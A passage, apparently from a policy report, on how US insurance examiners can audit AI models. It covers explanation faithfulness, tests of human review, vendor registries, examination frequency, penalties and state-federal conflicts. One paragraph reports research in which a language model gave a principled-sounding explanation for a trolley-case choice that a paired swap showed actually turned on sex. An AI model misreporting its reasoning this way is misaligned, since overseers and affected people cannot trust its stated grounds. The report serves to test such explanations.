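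Retraining a model can also change the explanations of its outputs. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point. The models predicted defaults almost equally well, but only some of the variables kept a consistent SHAP ranking. If an insurer retrains its pricing model every month, the main reason given for a customer's price could change even if her circumstances stay the same.

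US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and often use short reason codes to do so. A lender with a boosted-tree model has no simple weights to take these reasons from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank in that position could offer instead, including an approximation of what mattered most, the change that would have reversed the decision, and a sentence a loan officer writes afterwards.

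Checking whether such a reason is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did, is difficult because different tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a program denies a claim if the leak was gradual or if the policy had lapsed, and both are true. "Gradual leak" passes one common test because that fact alone is enough for a denial, but it fails another because the program would still deny the claim without it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of test. A homeowner deciding whether to appeal needs to know both grounds for the denial, so an insurance department should prefer a test that detects when one is missing.

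A language model can write its own explanation, which is usually more readable and may be no more faithful. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such justifications tended not to reflect the model's actual reasoning. More recent evidence is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions and explain them, then checked whether the explanations helped other models predict what the first would do in a similar case. The measure was

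gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation had sounded principled and never mentioned sex, but a single paired case showed that it was wrong.

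Examiners can't count on developers to have tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of such tests. An examiner should therefore treat a model's explanation as a prediction to test. If the model cites corrosion as the ground for denying the homeowner's claim, the examiner can delete the corrosion from the plumber's report and run the file repeatedly. If the model still recommends denial just as often, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

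### Evidence that human review is real

If an insurer argues that none of this matters much because a person makes the final decision, an examiner should ask for written proof. Imsirovic told regulators that "a human is in the loop" was the most consistent answer he received when he asked insurers about AI governance, but most of what he heard came in conversation, and he hadn't seen much documentation. This is one analyst's impression, since AM Best doesn't collect such information formally.

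Imsirovic said that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a result. An examiner can find evidence of all three. The claims software can record whether the adjuster opened the plumber's report or only the summary, and how long she spent. An adjuster who signs 90 denials in an eight-hour day has a little over five minutes for each, which might be enough for a broken windscreen but not for a disputed leak. Authority is harder to see in a log, so the examiner should look at performance targets and talk to staff. A target like the one reported at UnitedHealth would leave reviewers little authority, even if their job descriptions gave it to them.

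Review that always ends in approval may be little more than a click, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), an account of the meeting by a company that sells software for claims letters. Adjusters might also approve everything because the software is very accurate. To check, the examiner can have independent experts judge a random sample of its recommendations. If the experts find that 6% are wrong and adjusters reject only 1% of all recommendations, the adjusters catch at most one in six errors.

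An examiner can also measure how much the software's recommendations influence adjusters. For example, the insurer could take 200 borderline claims that the software recommends denying and hide the recommendation in a random half of them. If adjusters deny 30% of the claims without the recommendation and 85% with it, the software is in practice deciding many of those claims. The test doesn't show which group of decisions is right, so experts would still need to read some of the files.

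Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of whether human review works. The examiner arranges for adjusters to receive 30 plainly wrong recommendations in the usual way. One might be a denial that cites an exclusion the policy doesn't contain. If the adjusters approve 28 of the 30, the insurer can no longer rely on human review as a safeguard, even if its written procedures describe that review carefully.

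## Models supplied by outside vendors

An examiner can replay old claims or run paired tests only if the insurer can give her access to the model and its records. If the insurer bought the model, the vendor may hold both, and it usually has no insurance licence that a regulator could revoke.

### Who answers for a bought model

Insurance law applies to the insurer's decision, so an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim is liable whether its own staff or a software company built the model it used. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), a draft published in July, keeps this rule and adds that oversight of vendors does not reduce insurers' accountability. Any compensation the vendor owes the insurer is a matter for their contract.

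Insurance departments mainly have authority over the companies they license. At an August 2026 meeting on a privacy rule, Rhode Island's insurance director, Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer, asked how regulators could impose direct requirements on service providers when they had no authority over them. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, answered that legislatures could grant that authority to attorneys general or insurance departments, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026).

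The NAIC's model law on examinations, which most states have enacted in some form, lets a commissioner investigate other businesses when necessary to examine an insurer. A department could try to use this power to get a vendor's records, but only as part of examining a particular insurer, and a vendor in another state could force the department to go to court first.

### One request for validation records

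Suppose the home insurer in the earlier example bought its claims model, Water Triage 2.3, from a small software company. The insurer reported that the model agreed with adjusters on 94% of past claims. The examiner asks for the study behind that figure, including which claims it used, who judged them and how the errors varied by type of home.

The insurer has a contract, a user guide and a two-page summary containing the 94% figure, so it forwards the request to the vendor. The contract determines whether the vendor has to answer. The Model Bulletin advises insurers to seek terms that give them the right to audit the vendor or receive a qualified auditor's reports, and terms that require the vendor to cooperate when regulators ask about the insurer's use of the product.

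The Bulletin expects these terms only "where appropriate and available". This is realistic because a small insurer that buys a standard product often has to accept the vendor's contract as it stands. But it also means the vendors with the most bargaining power are the least likely to grant audit rights. An examiner can at least ask whether the insurer requested the terms, whether it considered other vendors, and what extra testing it did when the vendor refused.

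Even with both clauses in the contract, the examiner may not get the study:

- The vendor may send an auditor's report on something else. Many software companies have a SOC 2 report, which covers matters such as data security but not whether a model can recognize a sudden leak.
- The vendor may have tested the model on other insurers' claims and promised those insurers confidentiality.
- The vendor may consider the detailed error rates a trade secret. It might show them to the department but not to the insurer, which could use them to build a competing model.
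- The vendor may have built its product on another company's language model and have no validation records for that part.

A vendor also has reason to worry that its secrets could become public once the department has them. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, wrote that the confidentiality rules for examinations do not extend to vendors, and that most states treat filings with the department as public records. Its letter is in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, which also contains the letter Gyger and Bayerle (2026) wrote for the life insurers.

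The power to compel a deployer's records therefore covers only the records the deployer has or can obtain. The examiner can still ask the insurer to have independent experts test the model on a sample of the insurer's own claims. Their results would probably be better evidence than the vendor's study, because they would show how the model treats this insurer's customers.

That remedy works less well for a purchased score. If a vendor rates a roof's condition from aerial photographs and sends only a number, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the vendor used an old photograph or the neighbour's roof. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department told the NAIC group working on vendors that insurers don't have access to vendors' data sets and model details. Lindsey Klarkowski of the insurers' association NAMIC said its members had not reported problems getting information. Both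 could be right, because an insurer needs much less information to use a score than a regulator needs to judge it.

### The proposed registry

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft of a framework for vendors, according to NAIC (2025) minutes. It appeared in December 2025 as the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025). The July 2026 version is much narrower:

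| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers may use a vendor's data or models | Voluntary, through a single NAIC registry |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical care, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting of property and casualty insurance |
| Regulators' review | Approval of the vendor's governance, and power to disapprove a model | A store of documents, with no approval stage for registration |
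| If a vendor withholds information | A state may stop insurers from using the model | A state may stop insurers from using the data or model |

Regulators had signalled the change in March. *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein, 2026) reported that regulators wanted registration to provide transparency rather than serve as a full licensing process. The NAIC's summary of that meeting records a consensus to start with pricing and underwriting.

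Under the July draft, a vendor that registers would name its owners and responsible officers and describe how it governs its data and models. It would document each model's purpose, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would also list the insurers that bought the product, report material changes, and promise to answer regulators' requests within set times. Regulators could ask for bias test results and change logs. Every year a senior leader would have to attest that the governance programme works and that the products comply with insurance law in each state where insurers use them.

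For a pricing model, this would remove some of the obstacles the examiner faced. The vendor could send its validation study straight to the department without showing it to the insurer. If the vendor marked material confidential, the NAIC would share it only with states that have the legal authority to keep it confidential. But Water Triage is a claims model, so the July draft doesn't cover it.

Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, said it chose pricing and underwriting because vendors' models are common and important there and states already have experience reviewing them. Claims and other uses could follow in later phases. The choice is understandable, but it leaves out claims, where examiners probably know least. States already review insurers' rate filings, but insurers generally don't file their claims models with anyone.

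The draft is also unclear about whether third-party data and models must be filed in states that don't now require it. One clause would leave each state's requirements for filing data and models unchanged, but a later clause requires insurers or vendors to file any third-party data or model that an insurer uses. Lapham described the later clause as an additional requirement.

The NAIC received 11 comment letters on the July draft. Lapham hoped to have a final version ready for the autumn meeting, and the NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) scheduled the working group's session for November 16. California is considering similar questions separately, and its December 15 workshop will cover insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology, according to Insurance Journal.

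### Objections from vendors and insurers

Gyger and Bayerle wrote in February that they knew of no insurance code that allowed regulators to create a registration system for vendors. They proposed a voluntary system, and the July draft contains one. McKenney defended this approach, arguing that a compulsory system would need new state laws, which might differ from state to state, whereas regulators can set up a voluntary registry themselves.

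Kristen Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) doubted that the registry would be voluntary in practice, since a state could bar insurers from using a vendor's model. However, the draft applies this penalty to any vendor that doesn't supply requested information, whether or not it has registered. Regulators are right to keep the penalty, because without it a vendor with something to hide could ignore them. But it also hurts insurers that rely on the model and have done nothing wrong. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics, sensibly asked for a materiality threshold, written notice and time to fix the problem before the penalty applies.

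Vendors' best objection to the annual attestation came from Rehor and Laura Panesso of the data company Verisk, who pointed out that a vendor doesn't control how insurers use its product. An insurer might lawfully use a roof score to decide which homes to inspect but break the law by cancelling policies based on the score alone. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that vendors should sign for what they develop because they have large staffs that regulators lack. A better attestation would cover what the vendor knows, such as which tests it ran, on which version, and the results.

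The American InsurTech Council, which represents technology firms, objected that the registry would reveal which vendors each insurer uses. McKenney and Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada answered that this information is already public for rating and underwriting. The council's stronger argument, in its February letter, was that registration costs a small vendor about as much as a large one, so small vendors might leave and insurers would depend more heavily on a few big ones. A single registry should cost vendors less than separate registrations in every state. *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (Silverstein, 2025) reports that commenters at the December meeting had asked for registrations that carry over between states.

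### Two precedents for supervising suppliers

Insurance departments already supervise one type of outside supplier, the advisory organization. These organizations pool claims data from many insurers and project the cost of future claims. Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit to set a price. States license advisory organizations, partly to prevent competitors from using shared pricing data to fix prices. Departments can examine them directly, as they examine insurers.

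Some vendors now register as advisory organizations so that they can file their models. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, told the NAIC that vendors had done this in his state although they "are not really advisory organizations". He could revoke their registrations, make them withdraw or look for an alternative. Arizona has created a similar category for data and model vendors. These workarounds show that many vendors will accept direct oversight if it lets them file confidentially, but the resulting rules differ from state to state.

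Banking offers a broader precedent. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal regulators can examine certain work that a bank outsources as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Banks must notify their regulator of these contracts. The federal banking agencies examine major suppliers together and share the reports with those suppliers' client banks. Congress gave the federal credit union regulator a similar power to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem but let it expire at the end of 2001. Since then, the regulator has depended on vendors' consent.

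The banking approach suits AI better because regulators can examine outsourced work no matter who performs it. An insurance version would let a department examine how Water Triage handles claims without first deciding whether its vendor is an advisory organization. But each state would have to pass a law, and examiners would need new skills. Bank regulators' reviews of suppliers have focused on security and reliability, which are different problems from wrongful denials.

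### A shared model that changes without notice

Suppose 40 insurers use claims tools from a dozen vendors, and all the tools send claim files to the same general-purpose language model. The developer updates the model, which now gives corrosion more weight as evidence of a gradual leak. As a result, the insurers deny more claims from homeowners with burst pipes, though neither they nor their vendors have changed anything.

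The July draft would not catch this even if it covered claims. A vendor can't report a change it doesn't know about, and the developer may not have registered. AHIP asked regulators to exempt general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because their developers would probably refuse to register and health insurers could lose access to them. The AITC suggested a safe harbour for vendors that serve several industries and get less than 25% of their business from insurance, which would probably exempt the same models.

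The concern about losing access is credible, since insurers are a small part of these developers' market. But a complete exemption would excuse the only company that knows when the model changed. For many purposes, it would be enough to require the developer to give each version a fixed name, announce changes in advance and keep old versions available for a set period. Some developers already offer dated versions to business customers. Insurers could ask their vendors to use only those versions and to tell them when one will be retired.

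An insurer also needs a plan for losing access to a vendor's model. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft told the NAIC about a model that could no longer be exported outside the United States. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer advocate, asked whether the framework would require a documented fallback for when a vendor's system fails, and Lapham asked him to submit the point in writing.

### What one insurer can test and what only regulators can see

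An insurer can detect many unannounced changes without the developer's help. It could choose 300 closed claims, including rare cases such as homes with unusual plumbing, have experts agree on the right answers, and run the same files through the tool every week. If an update changes the recommendation on 5% of such claims, about 15 of the 300 answers will change. The insurer should compare that number with the usual variation between runs. The test can't show whether the vendor or the developer caused the change, but it gives the insurer a good reason to stop using the tool while it finds out.

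Watching denial rates is much less effective for a single company. Suppose each of the 40 insurers handles 500 water-damage claims a month and normally denies 20% of them, or 100. The update raises the rate to 22%, which adds 10 denials. If claims are independent, the standard deviation from chance alone is

√(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 9,

so 110 denials would look like an ordinary month. Across all 40 insurers, the update adds 400 denials to the usual 4,000, and the standard deviation is only about 57. A regulator with the combined figures would see an increase that chance could hardly explain.

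The increase might still have another cause, such as a cold winter that burst more old pipes, so the regulator would need to compare insurers that use the model with similar insurers that don't. That requires knowing which language model each vendor's product uses. The proposed registry would list each vendor's insurance customers, but the documents it requires do not expressly include the name of the underlying model. Departments already request model inventories from insurers and could ask them to add the language model's name and version.

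States would also have to share what they learn. In July, Raymond Guzman of Maryland asked whether one state could see vendors' responses to another state's concerns. Lapham wasn't sure the framework provided for this. If it doesn't, a vendor could give forty departments separate reassuring answers about the same fault.

Shared models also make it more likely that every insurer will reject the same good applicants, a harm that no insurer can measure with its own tests. Suppose five insurers each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants for home insurance. If their errors are independent, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3.2 million. If they all use the same model, data and cut-off, all five will reject the same one in 20. Each insurer's error rate is 5% in both cases. To find these applicants, a regulator would have to match rejections across companies, so each insurer would need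 to keep records of the people it rejected.

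## Examination frequency, staffing and enforcement

Matching rejections across forty insurers takes staff, and insurance departments already have far more companies than they can examine.

### How often examiners reach an insurer

Departments generally examine companies every three to five years, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021). Some states require this by law for certain companies. But the report's counts show that most market conduct examinations can't be following such a cycle. In 2020 departments completed 396 market conduct examinations and 138 that combined conduct with solvency, covering about 580 companies in total.

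The states' lists of licensed insurers total about 82,000 entries, counting each company once for every state where it is licensed. At the 2020 rate, examining every entry would take about 140 years. The pandemic may have slowed examinations that year, but low examination rates predate it. *Insurance Regulation* (GAO, 2003) found that seven of the nine states GAO visited had examined fewer than 2% of their licensed insurers in 2001.

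States also differ greatly in how often they examine insurers. California completed 84 conduct examinations in 2020, covering 130 of its roughly 1,400 licensed insurers. At that pace, it would take about eleven years to examine them all. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia led no examinations.

But the country had only 5,929 separate insurers, so 580 examined companies could be almost a tenth of the total. This is arguably the better comparison for AI, because if an insurer uses one model nationwide, a single examination in any state could expose a fault that affects customers in every state. However, some insurers are examined often and others not at all. Of 25 large insurers that answered a GAO survey, one had undergone 19 examinations in three years. Six had undergone none in that period, and four of those six had no record of ever being examined.

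The departments employed the equivalent of 207.5 full-time market conduct examiners in 2020, compared with 602.5 financial examiners. Forty percent of the conduct examiners worked in California, Missouri and New York, and seventeen states had none on staff, though some hire contractors. So the system is ongoing in that departments take complaints and screen data all year, but most insurers are rarely examined.

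### Sixty model versions in five years

Suppose an insurer updates its claims model every month, and an insurance department examines the insurer every five years using files from a 12-month period. The insurer runs 60 versions of the model over those five years, and the examiners see decisions from 12 of them.

A fault that lasts *m* months, and is equally likely to begin in any month, overlaps the examined period with probability

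(*m* + 11) ÷ 60, for *m* up to 49.

The chance is 20% for a fault that lasts one month, 38% for one that lasts a year and 58% for one that lasts two years.

Examiners may miss a fault even when it occurs during the period they examine. If it spoils 10% of decisions for one month, it affects about one in 120 of the year's files, and a random sample of 100 files would contain none of them about 43% of the time. Including the chance that the fault falls outside the examined period, the probability that examiners open even one affected file is about 11%.

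The final report can also arrive long after the model has changed. Insurers surveyed by GAO said an examination took an average of 3.9 years from first notice to final report, including 1.8 years to finish the report after fieldwork. A model updated monthly would change about 47 times in that period. Examinations can be much shorter, since California's examination of State Farm General took only eleven months.

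A five-year examination cycle suits a pricing formula that changes once a year much better than a model that changes every month, because the examiner has only five versions to check instead of 60. For faster-changing systems, the most useful remedy is probably for the insurer to archive every version. If the examiner has 300 test claims with agreed answers, a computer could quickly run each claim through all 60 versions, for a total of 18,000 tests. The results would show, for example, the month in which the model began to deny claims from homes with unusual plumbing, and the examiner could then review the real claim files from that month.

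An archive doesn't help if a vendor has already withdrawn the old version of its language model. It also doesn't get anyone compensated sooner, and a homeowner whose insurer wrongly denied her claim four years ago may have paid for the repairs herself or sold the house.

### Data calls, written questions and self-audits

Departments have faster tools than a full examination. They can issue a data call, which requires many insurers to report the same figures, or an interrogatory, which is a set of written questions to one company. The NAIC counted 2,134 focused inquiries and other market actions in 2020, about four times the number of conduct examinations. Washington State led no conduct examinations that year but completed 89 of these other actions.

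An insurance department can reach many companies through desk audits. Ohio completed 184 of them in 2001, along with 42 on-site examinations, according to GAO. The state's staff requested data from selected companies' files and used software to compare each company with its peers and with state law.

Targeted examinations are quicker because they cover fewer areas, but they are not much cheaper for insurers. Insurers in the survey paid an average of $94,000 for a targeted examination and $115,000 for a comprehensive one. Some state officials warned that the narrow scope made it harder to assess a company's compliance fully.

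A quarterly data call would fill the largest gap in the examination schedule for AI. Each insurer could report the outcome figures suggested earlier for the claims-triage model, such as rejected recommendations and reversed denials, for every version it ran. The department would then have some information about all 60 versions rather than 12.

Insurers supply their own figures, which is a weakness, and self-audits have the same weakness. A department can make both more reliable with random checks. Suppose it repeats three of an insurer's twelve monthly self-audits, chosen at random. If one of the twelve was false, the department has a 25% chance of choosing it. If four were false, it has about a 75% chance of choosing at least one. Repeating the audits requires the insurer to keep the model versions and test files, and the department to have someone who can rerun the tests.

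### Budgets and examiners' skills

State insurance departments together expected to spend almost $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2022. They collected $29 billion from the industry in 2020, mostly in premium taxes that go to the states' general funds. State governments could therefore pay for many more examiners if legislatures wanted them.

Industry fees and assessments supplied about 81% of the average department's funding in 2020, excluding five territories that reported no figures. Fines supplied less than 1%, so most departments gain little for their own budgets by levying them. This weakens a complaint GAO heard from some insurers, that comprehensive examinations were "fishing expeditions" that gave departments opportunities to levy fines.

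Insurers commonly reimburse the cost of an examination, so a department can hire a specialist to test a model at the insurer's expense. The District of Columbia used an outside consultancy for its study of car insurance. A department should check that such a firm doesn't also work for the insurer or the vendor that built the model.

Conduct examiners have long had less formal training than financial examiners. In 2003 every state required its financial examiners to have a recognized, independently certified level of expertise, but only two of the nine states GAO visited, New Mexico and Oregon, required certification for conduct examiners.

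Staff in the twelve states that piloted the NAIC's AI questionnaires received training in data science and AI governance. The NAIC has also proposed funding for online training and credentials, in partnership with the Society of Financial Examiners. The proposal's description mentions financial examiners and other "insurance regulation professionals", so conduct examiners may benefit, but it doesn't mention AI. It is unclear how many conduct examiners could run a paired test or detect that an insurer had supplied the wrong version of a model, tasks that take much more skill than reading the answers to a questionnaire.

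### Evidence on whether examinations work

There is little evidence that examinations improve insurers' conduct. GAO mostly measured how many examinations states conducted, how long they took and what they cost. It found no generally accepted standards for choosing which companies to examine, and recommended that the NAIC and the states agree on a common set. A state that conducts more examinations might protect customers better, or it might only repeat other states' work.

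GAO also described a PricewaterhouseCoopers study that found examiners focused too much on isolated errors in files and too little on the systems that keep a whole company within the law. The NAIC's new AI forms mostly cover controls, which is almost the opposite weakness.

Ten years later the Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury unit that monitors the industry, criticized the states again. In a 2013 report, it called their progress on modernization "uneven" and said Congress should consider direct federal involvement if they failed to reform soon, according to *Federal Regulation of Insurance May Be Necessary if States Do Not Modernize* (Jeffrey, 2013). David Sampson, who led an insurers' trade association, answered that there was "little if any objective proof" of critical gaps in state regulation, Insurance Journal (2013) reported. He had a point, but without a good measure of results,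 the states can't easily show that their system succeeds either.

Michael McRaith, a former director of the Federal Insurance Office, has since criticized the states' inconsistent treatment of data analytics, a problem more directly relevant to AI. In InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for the Federal Insurance Office?*, he lists it among the issues the states have not resolved. He would keep state regulation but add federal standards in selected areas.

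Consumer representatives at the NAIC commissioned a study of health insurance conduct examinations to identify the best practices. The study compared how small, medium-sized and large states use their resources. This comparison is useful to a department planning its work, but it doesn't measure whether insurers paid more valid claims after being examined.

National complaint totals don't show whether insurers' conduct has improved. States received nearly 470,000 complaints in 2001 and 246,900 in 2020. Better conduct could explain part of the fall, but so could changes in how departments count complaints or where unhappy customers complain.

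Comparing one company before and after an examination is misleading, because departments tend to examine companies after a bad year. In Indiana, American Freedom's complaint index fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025. If an examination had begun between those years, observers might have credited it with a fall that would have happened anyway.

A department could get much better evidence by choosing at random which companies to examine. Suppose its analysts identify 40 companies that deserve a closer look, but it has examiners for only 20. It could pick 20 at random, then compare their denial rates, payment times and reversed decisions with those of the other 20 over the next three years. It would examine any company with signs of urgent harm regardless, and leave that company out of the comparison. A new audit regime for AI should include this kind of test from the start, because it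 is much harder to add once auditors have settled habits.

The death-file cases are the best evidence that examinations can change conduct, but they were unusually large, and regulators already had a specific practice to look for.

### Fines, refunds and licences

A department can fine an insurer, order it to repay customers, or suspend or revoke its licence. Repayment compensates customers who lost money, while fines are supposed to make violations unprofitable.

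States collected $190.6 million in fines and penalties in 2020. Texas, California, New York and Florida collected 82% of that total, while Ohio collected $65,361. The total includes penalties on insurance agents and penalties for matters unrelated to customer treatment, so the amount for insurers' treatment of customers was lower.

These penalties are small relative to the industry's premiums. GAO put US insurance premiums at $735 billion a year in 2003. Even against that old figure, the 2020 penalties come to about 26 cents for every $1,000 of premium. This average doesn't show how much a fine hurts the company that pays it, but it gives little reason to think fines alone deter large insurers.

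The right size for a fine depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a pricing model overcharges customers by $2 million, and the department has a 10% chance of finding out. If it does, the insurer must refund all the money and pay a fine. On average, the insurer still profits from the practice unless the fine exceeds

$2 million × (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = $18 million.

For comparison, New York Life paid the states $15 million in its death-file settlement. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the necessary fine falls to $2 million. Better monitoring can therefore largely substitute for a harsher penalty.

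The calculation assumes that the insurer weighs the odds and knowingly keeps the money. Many faults in models are accidental, and bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine. But an insurer also decides how much to spend on looking for accidental faults, and it has less reason to look if it can keep the money from the ones nobody finds.

Refunds should also cover everyone the fault affected. California's examination of State Farm General recovered money only on the sampled files. When the fault is in a model, the insurer can often identify every affected customer by running the corrected version on past cases, and a department should require this.

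Licence action is the most severe sanction and the hardest to use against a large insurer, because its customers would have to find cover elsewhere. In 2020 departments revoked 1,468 agents' and agencies' licences but only 18 insurers' licences. The NAIC lists those 18 under financial and regulatory matters, while for market conduct it lists 1,159 administrative orders and five court orders. A narrower order suits AI better than licence action. A department could stop an insurer from using a particular model until the model passes a retest, while the company keeps selling policies and paying claims by other means.

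### How one finding spreads to other states

In all nine states that GAO visited, market conduct examiners reviewed only the files of their own state's residents. If AI audits had the same limit and a model harmed 2,000 people a year across thirty states, a refund order in one state would cover about 67 of them on average.

An insurer's home state can call a multistate examination and invite other states to take part, and each participating state may accept the resulting report. In a multistate settlement, a few states negotiate terms with the company and others can sign. The company then changes its practice in every participating state, and the regulators avoid repeating the same investigation. The death-file settlements grew in this way from a joint examination of one insurer by Illinois and Florida.

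In 2003 regulators told GAO that this kind of reliance suited life insurers better than property insurers, because life insurers tended to run the whole company from one plan, while property insurers varied more by region. A shared AI model makes property insurers' operations more alike across states. But state laws still differ, so the same recommendation from the model could be lawful in Ohio and unlawful in California.

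A settlement also binds only the insurer that signs it. If the fault came from a vendor's model, other insurers may continue to use that model. The states should therefore search their model inventories for the same product and version, and immediately send questions to any insurers using it.

### Confidential answers and public results

Examiners' working papers usually stay confidential, even when the department publishes the final report. So an insurer can admit a model's weaknesses to examiners without immediately alerting competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers.

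Insurers can't assume that their answers will stay confidential. *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (Silverstein, 2026) advises them to identify the legal basis for confidentiality before they answer and to mark every document as confidential. States in the pilot planned to rely on their examination powers to protect the answers. Answers may have weaker protection if a department sends the same questions informally.

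Some regulators also assured participants that they would not use the pilot to enforce compliance. This may have been reasonable while they were testing the forms, but it would be a mistake in a permanent programme. A department can act on an answer that it keeps from the public, but if it has promised not to enforce, an insurer could carry on using a model that the department knows wrongly denies claims.

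Secrecy also makes it harder to improve the evidence on examinations, because outside researchers can't compare what examiners found with what insurers did next. Departments could publish yearly totals without revealing trade secrets. For each use of AI, such as pricing or claims, they could report the number of models tested, faults found and customers refunded, and how long each correction took. They should also name a faulty product once insurers have had a chance to stop using it, since lenders or hospitals may have bought something similar from the same vendor.

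### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state regulation of AI. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026) explains that the order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list states' "onerous" AI laws and limit those states' access to some broadband grants. The department had not published its list by mid-July 2026.

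The executive order calls for a federal law to override conflicting state AI laws and lists areas that the law should leave alone, such as child safety. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Issues Statement Regarding AI Executive Order* points out that insurance is not specifically among them. The NAIC urged the administration to reconsider the order or at least affirm the states' role in regulating insurers' AI.

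An executive order can't override state law by itself, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state insurance laws from most federal statutes. Law360's *What Trump order limiting state AI regs means for insurers* (2025) concludes that the order should have no direct effect on the regulation of insurers' AI and that Congress is the real concern.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. House leaders dropped a second attempt from a defence bill that December, according to Law360. The White House has since urged Congress to override state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, although Levy reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers.

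A new federal law might leave much of an examiner's work unchanged. Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes* notes that the states' AI bulletins rest on laws that aren't specific to AI, so the intended override might not cover the bulletins. Examiners also don't need an AI law to cite an insurer for a late payment or an undocumented denial.

The federal task force has three main legal arguments against state AI laws: federal law overrides them, they burden interstate commerce, and they violate equal protection. The McCarran-Ferguson Act largely blocks the first two for insurance. It doesn't block the third, because Congress can't authorize a state to violate the Fourteenth Amendment.

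A Colorado case illustrates the third argument. The AI developer xAI sued to block a state law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact, in areas such as lending, hiring and insurance. The federal government joined the suit in April 2026, arguing that the law in effect forced companies to use race and sex when they built their models. Colorado has since revised the law. Sullivan & Cromwell warn that insurance rules with similar duties could face the same challenge, though the case law is still developing.

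This puts tests for racial disparities at greater legal risk than any other part of the examination. A department could reduce the risk if it, rather than the insurer, ran the comparison of premiums and losses described earlier. The insurer would then not have to use race to build its model, and the department could justify any changes it ordered by cost. A rule requiring equal average prices would be much harder to defend.

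## Applying the method outside insurance

State law gives an insurance examiner most of what she needs before she opens a file. The department can withdraw the insurer's licence, and the insurer must keep records and let her inspect them. Each claim file contains a decision about a named person, and insurance law sets out when that decision is wrong. A government that wants to examine AI in another industry has to find these five conditions there or create them by legislation.

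| Condition | Hiring | Bank lending | General-purpose assistant or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence the state can withdraw | Usually none | Yes, the bank's charter | None |
| A duty to keep records | Yes, job applications for about a year | Yes, consumer credit applications for about two years | No general US duty to keep conversations |
| A decision about a named person | Yes | Yes, with reasons for a refusal | Rarely |
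| A standard of wrongful treatment | Discrimination law, but no right to a job | Discrimination law and detailed credit rules | Mostly general law on deception and unsafe products |
| A supervisor with the right to inspect | Agencies that mostly wait for complaints | Yes, on a regular schedule | None that inspects regularly |

### New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City already requires audits of some hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021 on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

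The auditor calculates the adverse impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool accepts or rejects candidates, the ratio compares the share of each group that advances. If the tool gives scores, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The score-based ratio can be badly misleading. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

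Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They criticized the audits for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools, and for leaving out candidates who hadn't stated their race or sex. Leaving out these candidates can change a result substantially. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. The tool might also select 40 of another 100 candidates whose sex the employer doesn't know. If half of those candidates are women, and the tool selected 10 of the women and 30 of the men, the ratio for all 300 candidates is (55 ÷ 150) ÷ (80 ÷ 150), or about 0.69.

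*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave important choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. The law sets no pass mark either, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool unless someone stopped it under a different law.

### Why so few audits appeared

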